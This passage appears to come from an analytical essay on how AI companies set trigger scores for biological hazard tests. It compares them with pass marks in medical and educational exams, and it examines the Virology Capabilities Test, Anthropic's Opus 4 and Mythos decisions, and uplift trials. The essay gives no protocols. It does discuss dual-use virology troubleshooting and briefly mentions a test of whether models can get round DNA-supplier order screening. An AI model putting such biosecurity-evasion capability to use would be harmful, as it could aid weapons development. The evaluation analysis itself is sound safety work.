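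AI companies also get much poorer feedback on their thresholds than hospitals get on their pass marks. A hospital with a bad pass mark sees a steady stream of trainees who do better or worse than their scores predicted. A company can retest a model more easily than a hospital can retest a trainee, but retesting only produces another score, not evidence of what happens after release. If the company clears a dangerous model, it may learn of the mistake only from an attack, and attacks are rare and hard to trace to a source of advice. If it restricts a harmless model, it may never find out that the restriction was unnecessary.

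### Cut scores as disciplined judgements

Specialists in educational measurement could object that all this asks too much of a hazard test, since many of them hold that no exam has a true cut score. According to Cizek, early researchers tended to treat a pass mark as an unknown statistical quantity to be estimated. By the late 1970s they were arguing over whether setting standards was a science at all. Cizek drops the idea of a true score and, borrowing from the legal notion of due process, defines standard setting as properly following a rational set of rules that produces a number.

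This was partly an answer to Glass's charge that standards are arbitrary. James Popham, another critic of Glass, replied that a standard can rest on judgement without being capricious. Shepard agrees but thinks Glass is partly right, because people just above and just below a pass mark are practically indistinguishable. Results also depend on how the mark is set. In one general surgery exam, one method failed 23% of candidates and another failed 46%. Practical pressures can also change a pass mark. Georgia set one for new teachers during a shortage, found that too few passed to fill the jobs, and lowered it.

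Shepard would still keep pass marks for certification, because somebody has to decide who gets a licence, and a flawed mark on a good test can lead to better decisions than no test. Shepard would rather do without cut scores where nobody needs a yes-or-no decision, as in judging whether a school programme works.

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, so, like licensing boards, they need cut scores of some kind. It would be unfair to demand more precision from them than medicine has, but fair to expect the same discipline. Cizek wants standard setters to define what the score is meant to express, choose qualified judges and train them, document how they worked, and look for outside evidence that the result is reasonable. A company that adopts the expert baseline because it is available has skipped that process.

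The process matters because a cut score looks more objective once it is in use. *Standard Setting 101*, a Bar Examiner article for people who run lawyers' licensing exams, explains that applying a pass mark takes no judgement. The judgement has already gone into designing the exam and choosing the mark.

Shepard discusses James Block's proposal to choose pass marks by experiment. Researchers would try different marks, measure how well pupils did later, and plot the results. If later performance jumped at one score, the mark would be obvious. Real curves tend to rise gradually, so someone still has to decide how much later success is enough. A panel with a curve relating test scores to uplift would likewise have to decide how much uplift is too much. But it would at least know how much uplift went with each score, which it cannot learn from a careful judgement procedure alone.

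### When a prediction passes for a standard

One remedy would be to set the cut score where a model is predicted to give a worrying amount of uplift, but this can go wrong, as Ho (2012) explains in *Off Track*, a paper on school and college exams. American testing companies had begun to define "college ready" as the score that gave a student, say, a 65% chance of a certain grade average. Ho accepts that such predictions can be accurate, but objects that the resulting score mixes how demanding the standard is with how well the test predicts.

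Put both the test and the later outcome on a scale with an average of 0 and a spread of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. If the outcome has to reach Y, the test score that predicts it is

X = Y / r

Suppose that success means beating the bottom 30% of students on a later exam, so that Y is about −0.52. If the earlier test has a correlation of 0.7 with the later exam, the cut score is −0.75 and 77% of students are "on track". If the correlation is only 0.3, the cut score falls to −1.75 and 96% are on track, even though the students are no better prepared. A test that predicts less well gives forecasts closer to the average, which is above the standard for success, so nearly everyone is forecast to succeed.

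With a high bar, as in a hazard test, the error goes the other way. Suppose a company worries about models whose uplift is at least one standard deviation above the average, which is about 16% of models if uplift follows a bell curve. If the test has a correlation of 0.8 with uplift, the predictive cut score is 1.25 standard deviations above the average score, and about one model in ten exceeds it. If the correlation is 0.3, the cut score is 3.33 standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one model in 2,000 exceeds it. A reader who saw only the second cut score might conclude that models were far from dangerous, when the cut score was that high because the test was a poor predictor of uplift.

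Ho recommends first checking whether the test predicts the outcome well enough to support any cut score. If it does, the standard should come from a judgement about the level of performance, with predictions added cautiously afterwards and rechecked over time. If the correlation is too low, Ho advises against setting such a cut score.

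## The claim that models outperform expert virologists

Tests of whether AI could help someone misuse biology often use the same expert baseline, the 22.1% average score of specialist virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). In April 2025 the test's developers announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 43.8% and beaten 94% of the specialists. The result surprised the developers, and it remains one of the strongest from a written hazard test.

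### How the test was built

SecureBio developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, and describes the process in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The developers recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate research experience, and they averaged nearly six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next.

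Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. They cover virology methods that could be used for both good and harm, and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general laboratory techniques and a small amount of material that it judged too hazardous.

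The VCT is a much better design than a textbook quiz because it asks about failed experiments. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, compare it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of conceptual knowledge on which OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% and human experts 60%. A model could beat experts on the WMDP just by having read more, and still be useless to someone whose experiment had just failed. It is harder to dismiss VCT scores this way.

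The web-search screen also removes some of the confounding that Cook and Hatala warn about, since a patient reader with no laboratory experience should do badly on the questions that survived. This benefit is less clear for models, which SecureBio suspects have pieced together practical knowledge from far more fragments in papers, online forums and patents than a person could search through in an afternoon. The screen therefore shows that the answers are hard to find, but not that knowing them requires laboratory experience.

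### How the experts sat it

The fullest description of the expert baseline is in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later trial of novices, co-written by some of the test's developers. Experts had to pick out all the correct statements from the 4 to 10 given with each question. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource, including the internet, except AI models and colleagues.

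They also answered only questions in specialities they had named, so a virologist who works on one family of viruses did not lose marks for knowing little about another. This makes the comparison more generous to the experts than most. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, nobody received a question that they had helped to write or review.

The experts averaged 22.1%. SecureBio makes two comparisons with o3 that are easy to run together. The 43.8% is o3's score on the whole test, whereas the experts' average comes from many different sets of questions, one for each expert. For the 94% figure, SecureBio compared o3 with each expert on that expert's own questions, which is the fairer contest. (Hendrycks and Hiscott put o3 at the 95th percentile and count 57 contributing virologists, so the accounts differ slightly.)

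Older models had already beaten most of the experts on the matched questions. GPT-4o beat 53% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75% and o1 89%. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, more than a year before the result came out.

The VCT also passes the known-groups check comfortably, since novices with internet access but no AI scored 5.1% in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. It therefore resembles the invented test above, on which novices averaged 5% and experts 25%.

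### Is o3 twice as good as a virologist?

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, reports that o3 performs "twice as well as expert virologists" on the text-only part of the VCT. This is correct as a comparison of o3's score with the expert average, but how well it describes ability depends heavily on how the test awards marks.

A VCT answer earns credit only if it identifies every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who judges five statements out of six correctly gets the same mark as someone who judges none correctly. Suppose that every question has six statements and that a test taker judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

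score = p⁶, so p = score^(1/6)

By this estimate, the experts judged about 78% of statements correctly (0.221^(1/6) ≈ 0.78) and o3 judged about 87% correctly (0.438^(1/6) ≈ 0.87), which is better but not twice as good. Their error rates per statement were therefore about 22% and 13%, so o3 made about 40% fewer mistakes.

If the accuracy per statement stays fixed and only the number of statements changes, the ratio between the scores changes too:

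| Statements per question | Experts' score | o3's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 87% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 37% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 22% | 44% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8% | 25% | 3.1 |

The last three rows are all within the VCT's actual range of 4 to 10 statements. A test designer could therefore make o3 look 1.6 or 3.1 times as good as a virologist by choosing the number of statements, without any change in the ability of either.

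The assumption of independence is false. Someone who understands an experiment tends to get all its statements right, and someone who has misread it will get several wrong. An expert who judged 95% of statements correctly on a quarter of the questions and 61% on the rest would also score about 22%, with an average accuracy of only 70%. The calculation therefore gives an upper estimate of accuracy per statement, and the true gap between o3 and the experts could be larger or smaller than nine points.

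All-or-nothing marking is reasonable because coin flips on six statements would succeed only 1.6% of the time, and because one wrong adjustment out of six may ruin a laboratory experiment. But whether a user needs the whole answer or would benefit from most of it depends on the task. A novice who can try again tomorrow might benefit considerably from advice that is 78% right.

### Scores since April 2025

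Justen ran 27 models from the major developers, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight biology tests, ten times each. Over that period the top score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold. Several models also matched or beat experts on other hard tests, including one on planning how to copy DNA. Asking models to reason step by step helped less than Justen expected, though the extended reasoning built into some newer models usually raised scores.

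Companies have since reported much higher scores. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing, gives scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives three more, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) gives the highest. The third column shows the result of the six-statement calculation for each score.

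| Test taker | VCT score | Implied accuracy per statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own sub-fields | 22.1% | 78% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 83% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 85% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | 87% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 89% | *RSP Evaluations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 91% | *RSP Evaluations* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | 91% | Anthropic |
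| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 92% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 91% | Anthropic |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | 93% | xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | 94% | xAI |

Grok 4.6's score is about three times the expert average, although its implied accuracy per statement is 94%, compared with 78% for the experts. That is still more than two-thirds fewer errors per statement, a large difference for anyone relying on the answers.

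Small differences in the table mean little, because the companies run the test with their own software and settings. Anthropic recently updated its version so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful. With a cut score between 55% and 59%, how these two models were classified would have depended on which version of the test Anthropic ran.

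Some developers use only part of the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model built for programming, uses only the 101 text-only questions. The model did no better than other open models, but it did about as well as the human experts. If a programming model can match specialist virologists on a hazard test, the test can no longer rule out much at that level. The score could mean that general training now produces this kind of knowledge, or that language models can easily reach 22% for reasons that have little to do with virology.

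Nobody knows how high a perfect virologist would score, either. Justen found that models had stopped improving on several older biology tests well short of 100%, and suspected that the tests contained errors. In the VCT, SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. The developers have not said that the models were right. If some of them were, part of the gap between 67% and 100% comes from errors in the key rather than mistakes by the model.

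### What the comparison supports

The result supports the narrow but still impressive claim that, on these questions and under these conditions, leading models choose the right set of statements more often than specialists working alone in their own fields. Chow made a broader claim in the TIME article *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*, writing that models outperform virologists with doctorates "in problem-solving in wet labs". The models in the study answered questions about problems that somebody else had already noticed, photographed and written up, and none of them solved a problem in a laboratory.

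Cai, who works on SecureBio's tests, explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio gives the model the necessary information about an experiment and asks which factors to change. Cai calls the VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only single exchanges. The VCT's question writers, who have years of experience, chose the details for the model. That preparation is a large share of the work. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which of forty details matters, or that it has failed at all.

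A real user can ask follow-up questions and send more photographs, so a conversation could be more useful than a single answer, though it could also be less useful. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the VCT's expert baseline to well above it within a year. But Anthropic does not consider quiz performance enough to judge the risk, and wants uplift trials as well.

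SecureBio's explanation of the result is also modest. Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists, so the score measures how often a test taker agrees with that consensus. Individual experts agreed with it less often than the developers had expected. SecureBio thinks the models did better because their training data contain the views of many experts, so their answers reflect something like "the wisdom of the crowd".

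The six-statement calculation shows how far a very small crowd would get. Suppose three specialists, each right about 78% of the time and making their mistakes independently, vote on every statement. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.87

and the trio would get about 44% of the questions entirely right. That is o3's score. Real colleagues share some of their mistakes, so voting would help them less than this, though they could also talk a problem through, which might help more. On this simple model, the gap between a specialist and o3 is about the gap between working alone and asking two colleagues.

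This makes the headline sound less alarming, but it may not be reassuring. Professional virologists already have colleagues and someone planning an attack in secret probably doesn't, so a model that can stand in for two knowledgeable colleagues could be more useful to that person than to any of the experts who took the test.

### What the developers concluded about access

According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the developers argue that an AI's ability to match specialists at troubleshooting methods open to serious misuse "should itself be considered a highly dual-use technology", meaning one that can serve both helpful and harmful ends. They recommend keeping such abilities out of publicly available systems and giving researchers at suitable institutions access after identity checks, but they do not propose a score at which a model becomes dangerous. xAI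 added safeguards to its models as a result of the study.

The developers' other accounts are similar in substance. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that public models had overtaken the experts many months before anyone measured it, which is a good argument for testing models before release. SecureBio wants public models to withhold expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while keeping it available to legitimate researchers. SecureBio also says that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", because virologists use every technique in it for beneficial work.

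SecureBio considers the objection that a person needs expertise even to ask such detailed questions. It grants that this is partly true, but answers that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can take a beginner to the point of getting stuck, which is where the VCT's questions start. This is plausible, and if it is right, beginners with a model should get further in a laboratory than beginners without one. When SecureBio wrote, it described studies testing this as still to come, and it had only participants' opinions. Almost all the participants it asked expected large productivity gains from a model as good as themselves at VCT-like problems, but none of them was using one.

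Hendrycks and Hiscott go much further and write that public models with these skills "increase biorisk by orders of magnitude". They reason that a few hundred people from top virology programmes have had the skills to make a biological weapon, and few if any have wanted to. If hundreds of millions of people can get the same skills from a model, it is far more likely that one of them will have both the skill and the intent.

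The multiplication is sound, and it shows why even a small uplift per person could matter. But the argument depends on a person with a chatbot having roughly "the same skills" as a trained virologist, whereas the VCT shows that the chatbot's written answers are better than a virologist's. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves say that no freely available model at the time could create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

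Their practical advice does not depend on risk increasing by orders of magnitude. They want default filters on the most dangerous topics and a vetting process for researchers who need the filters removed. If these measures have few drawbacks, a much smaller increase in risk would justify them.

### What 22.1% means as a line

Companies have since treated the expert average as a mark of concern, which seems natural because specialists could do harm if they chose. Anthropic, for example, calls a VCT score notable when it reaches 22.1%. Yet the specialists run laboratories and publish results despite getting nearly four in five of the test's questions wrong.

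SecureBio made the test hard on purpose, so the experts' low average of 22.1% does not reflect badly on them. The question writers picked problems they thought people were most likely to fail without experienced guidance, and the web-search screen removed the easier ones. If SecureBio had kept those, the experts would almost certainly have scored higher with the same knowledge, so their average depends partly on which questions it removed.

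The rules for the experts also affected the baseline. SecureBio's author recalls that doctoral research often meant showing pictures of a failed experiment to several colleagues and asking what to try next. The experts in the baseline could not consult colleagues. They also could not rerun the experiment, which is how scientists usually find out whether a guess was right. If three specialists could confer, and if the voting calculation is roughly correct, the baseline would be close to 44%, and every model that SecureBio reported in April 2025 would have been at or below it, though just as useful to an attacker.

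The experts' low average suggests that much of a virologist's ability lies outside the test, in hands-on skill, colleagues and the chance to try again. If so, the late or flat curve is more likely than the early one. A more worrying possibility is that specialists often get stuck and recover only because they have help and time. In that case, troubleshooting advice is a real bottleneck for anyone without those advantages, and a model that scores well below the expert average could still be useful to them.

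Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about the opposite mistake, that companies are setting thresholds so high that virologists, whose skills are enough to cause severe harm, would count as no cause for concern. This is a fair criticism of any company that treats a score above the expert baseline as safe, though it doesn't show that danger starts at the baseline.

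## Trigger scores used by AI companies

Some companies use hazard tests to make decisions by setting written trigger scores, the scores at which they treat a result as cause for concern. Anthropic's May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 is unusually well documented because the company published many of its triggers, the model's scores and the final decision together.

### What Anthropic had to decide

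Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. In 2025, the company assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher levels requiring stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. ASL-3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. ASL-4 applied to models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

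Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, divides the tests into rule-out and rule-in. Most were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests are more difficult to run because they require consistent success on harder tasks and usually involve trials with people. One team tested several versions of each model from different points in training and compiled their scores into a report. Another team criticised the report, and then the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy made the decision.

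Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, was placed under ASL-2, the same level as the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it had not determined that the model did so, and it called the stricter safeguards precautionary and provisional.

### A trigger that three models exceeded

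Anthropic set its trigger for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) at the expert baseline, the 22.1% that specialist virologists averaged. It would consider the threshold reached if a model matched that score when tested with a serious effort to get its best performance.

Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 all exceeded the 22.1% trigger on the VCT, but only Opus 4 got the stricter safeguards, so Anthropic cannot have based the decision on that trigger alone. Anthropic described the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separated models that needed stricter safeguards from models that didn't. The table shows the main biological tests that Anthropic ran on both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

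| Test | Trigger | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1%, the expert average | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Two long virology tasks done by the model itself | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
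| Questioning by biosecurity specialists | No score | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, not enough to increase harm |

Opus 4 crossed a rule-in line on only one of the two long virology tasks. On the weapons questions, it did no better than Sonnet 4. In the planning trial, it stayed within the limit Anthropic had called acceptable. Someone who applied the triggers mechanically could have argued for strict safeguards on all three models because of the VCT, or on none of them because of the planning trial.

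Anthropic instead weighed the evidence as a whole, and the specialists' opinions seem to have mattered a good deal. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. This is a reasonable way to decide, but it makes the trigger scores closer to prompts for discussion than to thresholds.

The VCT also ranked the two weaker models differently from the planning trial. Sonnet 4 scored below Sonnet 3.7 on the VCT but gave slightly more uplift, 1.70 times against 1.53. That difference is well within the noise of such small trials, and Anthropic tested the two models in different rounds. Still, these were among the few models with both kinds of result, and the VCT did not predict which would help people more.

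### Matching experts on 27 questions out of 33

The set of 33 questions about biological weapons is a clear example of known-groups validation. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience wrote the questions. In the summer of 2024, three groups provided baselines: novices with degrees in science or technology, intermediates with degrees in the relevant field, and experts with doctorates in it. Specialists then graded the answers by hand.

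Anthropic set the trigger at matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions, which means at least 27. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat them on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and an earlier Sonnet model. Anthropic described 17 as well below the threshold of concern but warned that hand grading made the scores unreliable.

Suppose that Anthropic compared the model with the average expert on each question. A typical expert would beat that average about half the time, on 16 or 17 questions, which matches Opus 4's result. If each question were a coin flip, such an expert would reach the trigger of 27 only about once in 6,000 attempts. Real experts would reach it more often, because some are better than their colleagues on nearly every question. But 27 is still far above an ordinary expert's score, so a score of 17 can't show that a model falls short of expert knowledge.

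Anthropic used expert baselines in two different ways in the same report. On the VCT, a model reached the trigger by equalling the average specialist, but on the weapons questions it had to do much better than the experts. A third rule required a model to reach human level on all four sets of questions taken from LAB-Bench, a public test of biology research skills. Opus 4 did so on three and fell well short on the fourth, which was about interpreting figures. Each rule might be sensible by itself, but neither the baselines nor the order of the groups explains why the rules differ.

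For the 27-question trigger, Anthropic also used the model's own answers in place of those of an "uplifted novice", a beginner working with the model. This assumes that the beginner would score as well as the model does alone. The company could have checked this by giving the same questions to novices with access to the model, since it already had scores for novices without it.

### The planning trial and its limits

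The planning trial measured uplift directly, so it avoids most of these problems. Anthropic recruited outside participants in groups of 8 to 10 and gave them up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

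| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Under the limits Anthropic had set, uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more, or a gain of 0.8 in the raw score, would create significant additional risk. Anthropic attributed these figures to "our threat analysis" and published no derivation. It judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold, and Opus 4 close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out ASL-3.

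In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that nobody outside Anthropic can tell where the limits came from. (This is Anson Ho, not the Ho who wrote *Off Track*.) They also note that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

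The alternative limit has the same problem, because adding 80 points to a baseline of 25% gives 105%. If 100% was the maximum score, the greatest possible uplift in this trial was 4 times, or 75 points. No model could then have reached either version of the upper limit, so neither version could have ruled a risk in. The two versions agree when the group without the model scores 20%, because five times 20% and 20% plus 80 points both equal 100%. Anthropic may have expected a baseline of 20% or lower when it chose the limits.

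With the internet-only group averaging 25%, a score of 70% would have reached the lower limit of 2.8 times. But the result depended heavily on the internet-only group's performance. If that group had averaged 22% and the Opus 4 group had still scored 63%, the uplift would have been 2.86 times, which is over the limit. That three-point change is small compared with the published margin of 13 points. Taking the published margins at face value, the ratio for Opus 4 could be as low as 50/38, or 1.3, and as high as 76/12, or 6.3. That range includes both limits, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as safely below 2.8.

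The ratio is a poor measure of risk because a plan that scores 63% is not 2.5 times as likely to work as one that scores 25%. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical failure, including those who used Opus 4, so possibly none of the plans would have worked. A model could also raise the average score very little while correcting the one mistake that would have stopped an attacker. To infer risk from plan scores, Anthropic needs to estimate how the chance of success changes with the score.

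Anthropic acknowledges most of this. It calls written trials much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, which also involve hands-on skill, materials and persistence, but says it kept similar limits to be conservative. It is not sure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world, and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimate. The 2.8 and the 5 presumably come from that model. If so, publishing its structure would let outsiders check the limits, and Anthropic could probably do so without revealing the dangerous details.

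### The precautionary defence

Anthropic's decision can be sound even if none of its trigger scores marks a harm threshold, because a test that can rule out danger may be unable to confirm it. A high score removes the reassurance that a low one gives, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The company must then decide under uncertainty, and unnecessary safeguards usually do much less damage than missing ones.

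According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's policy requires the stricter safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Opus 4 met the second condition.

Ho and Berg accept this reasoning. They think poor results on the existing tests are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are highly ambiguous. They conclude that the tests are not strong evidence that language models can help amateurs develop biological weapons, but make the danger plausible enough that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its safeguards.

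Ho and Berg reach this view after considering two objections from people who doubt that chatbots add much risk. The first is that making a weapon takes physical skill that people learn only by doing and that written tests don't measure. Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists treat such skill as one obstacle among several, and not obviously the largest. The second is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They reply that many people already have access to one. These replies show only that the objections don't rule out the danger, which is enough for the precautionary argument.

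The argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the harm threshold, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If the burden of safeguards is a fiftieth of the harm they would prevent, a 2% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them. The company doesn't need to know where the harm threshold is, only that the probability is at least that high. But filters on biological topics sometimes block legitimate researchers, and a company that applied this reasoning to every conceivable danger might never release a model.

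The defence supports adding safeguards to models that score above the trigger, but it doesn't justify releasing lower-scoring models without them. That would require a trigger below the harm threshold, and an expert baseline may not be that low. On the invented hazard test, for example, using the expert baseline as the trigger would wrongly clear Model A if the early curve is true and only 1 point of uplift is tolerable. A precautionary trigger would be close to the novice score, as in the example from McCaslin and colleagues. On the VCT, the novice score was 5.1%, far below the 22.1% that Anthropic used.

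A test also stops helping to rule out a hazard once every new model passes it. By 2025 this had happened with the VCT, and Ho and Berg found that models had quickly saturated most other public biology tests. Anthropic could still clear Sonnet 4 because it had other evidence, mainly the planning trial and the specialists' reports. If it had relied on the VCT alone, a consistently cautious policy would have required the stricter safeguards for both Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7, which was already on the market.

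### How other developers compared in 2025

Ho and Berg examined the published biological testing of eight AI developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Opus 4. OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, including an unpublished set of questions on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less. Ho and Berg found no published biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though xAI has since begun to publish VCT scores.

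They also credit Anthropic with giving more detail about its risk thresholds than OpenAI did. This exposes Anthropic to more criticism, since its odd 125% would have gone unnoticed if it had published less. Google DeepMind's capability threshold, described earlier, is about uplift, which is the right quantity, but has no score attached.

Companies mostly run their private tests on their own models, so a trigger set by one company can't be applied to another's products. Ho and Berg note that o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4 but never went through Anthropic's planning trial, so nobody outside the companies could say whether it would have scored above or below 2.53. They also argue that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result creates extra work and delay, and suggest that readers might trust tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security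 Institute more.

Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about real danger than LAB-Bench, part of which asks a model to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so even a perfectly accurate expert baseline on such a test can be a poor measure of how much the model would help them.

### From triggers to "notable" scores

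Anthropic has since moved away from pass-or-fail triggers. According to *RSP Evaluations*, the version of its policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, and the company now publishes those assessments in regular risk reports.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines the CB-1 threshold as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, nearly the same wording as the old ASL-3 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. After more than a year of further testing, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached the threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had, because the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that it already treated this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 also treats that model as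 having CB-1 capabilities.

Anthropic's reference score for the VCT is still 22.1%, the expert average, but the company now calls it a benchmark of notable capability. The new name is better because it no longer implies that danger starts at the expert average. Mythos 5.1 scored far above 22.1%, and it exceeded the 80% benchmark on both long virology tasks, with 81% and 87%. Anthropic concludes only that the model's capabilities may cross the CB-1 threshold.

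Anthropic also plans to retire an automated test of whether a model can get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because it increasingly doubts that the results are much use for predicting whether a design would work in reality. It considers automated tests as a whole necessary but not sufficient for judging biological risk.

Precaution may keep the location of a harm threshold unknown. Anthropic says that when the right safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the state of the art. This is a sensible use of limited time for a single release, but over many releases the company collects less evidence of how uplift changes with test scores.

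Much of the debate has moved to a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. One of the automated tests for this threshold, a computer-based design task, compares the model with 57 skilled people. Its two benchmarks are the group's 75th percentile and its best member, whereas the VCT uses the average specialist. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile, and Anthropic says that it matches top performers in the American labour market. This result did not trigger the threshold either, because the company regards the task only as an early indicator.

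The more important evidence comes from specialists who work with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The scale is based on known groups, with a 1 comparable to a junior specialist, a 3 to a knowledgeable one, and a 4 to a world-leading expert. Of the three chemistry experts, two gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 and the third gave it a 0, meaning no useful help. The biology experts' median was 2. No expert has yet given any model a 4. When three raters disagree this much, the result depends a lot on who they are and how well they use the model.

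In another exercise comparing known groups, Anthropic's partner Frontier Design Group asked five teams to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease in 16 hours. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were generalists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

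If specialists would normally do much better than generalists, the narrower gap is evidence of uplift, and more relevant than a model's own exam score. But no teams worked without the model, so the size of the gap without it is a matter of opinion. Seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. Five teams are also too few to show that a difference has disappeared.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. As long as the safeguards on the public version hold, no one has to know exactly where the CB-1 threshold lies.

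The newest results have not clarified the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes graders' estimates that people without Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce work that teams had done with it. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but asks what higher number would have shown that it had. Anthropic could say whether 30 or 60 days would be enough, and why. Mowshowitz also describes these judgements as based on "vibes" that have mostly led to good decisions, and doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in advance.

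### Comparing a new model with an existing one

Some developers avoid setting an absolute threshold by asking only whether a new model is more dangerous than what people can already get. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Reflection's rule is that a release should not add to existing risk. It rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

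In terms of uplift, the rule replaces the person without AI with a person who has the best available model:

marginal uplift = P(success with the new model) − P(success with the best existing model)

Beam beat the expert reference scores on all four of the biology knowledge tests that Reflection ran, by a wide margin.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, revised text-only version | 21.1% | 52.0% | 50.5% |
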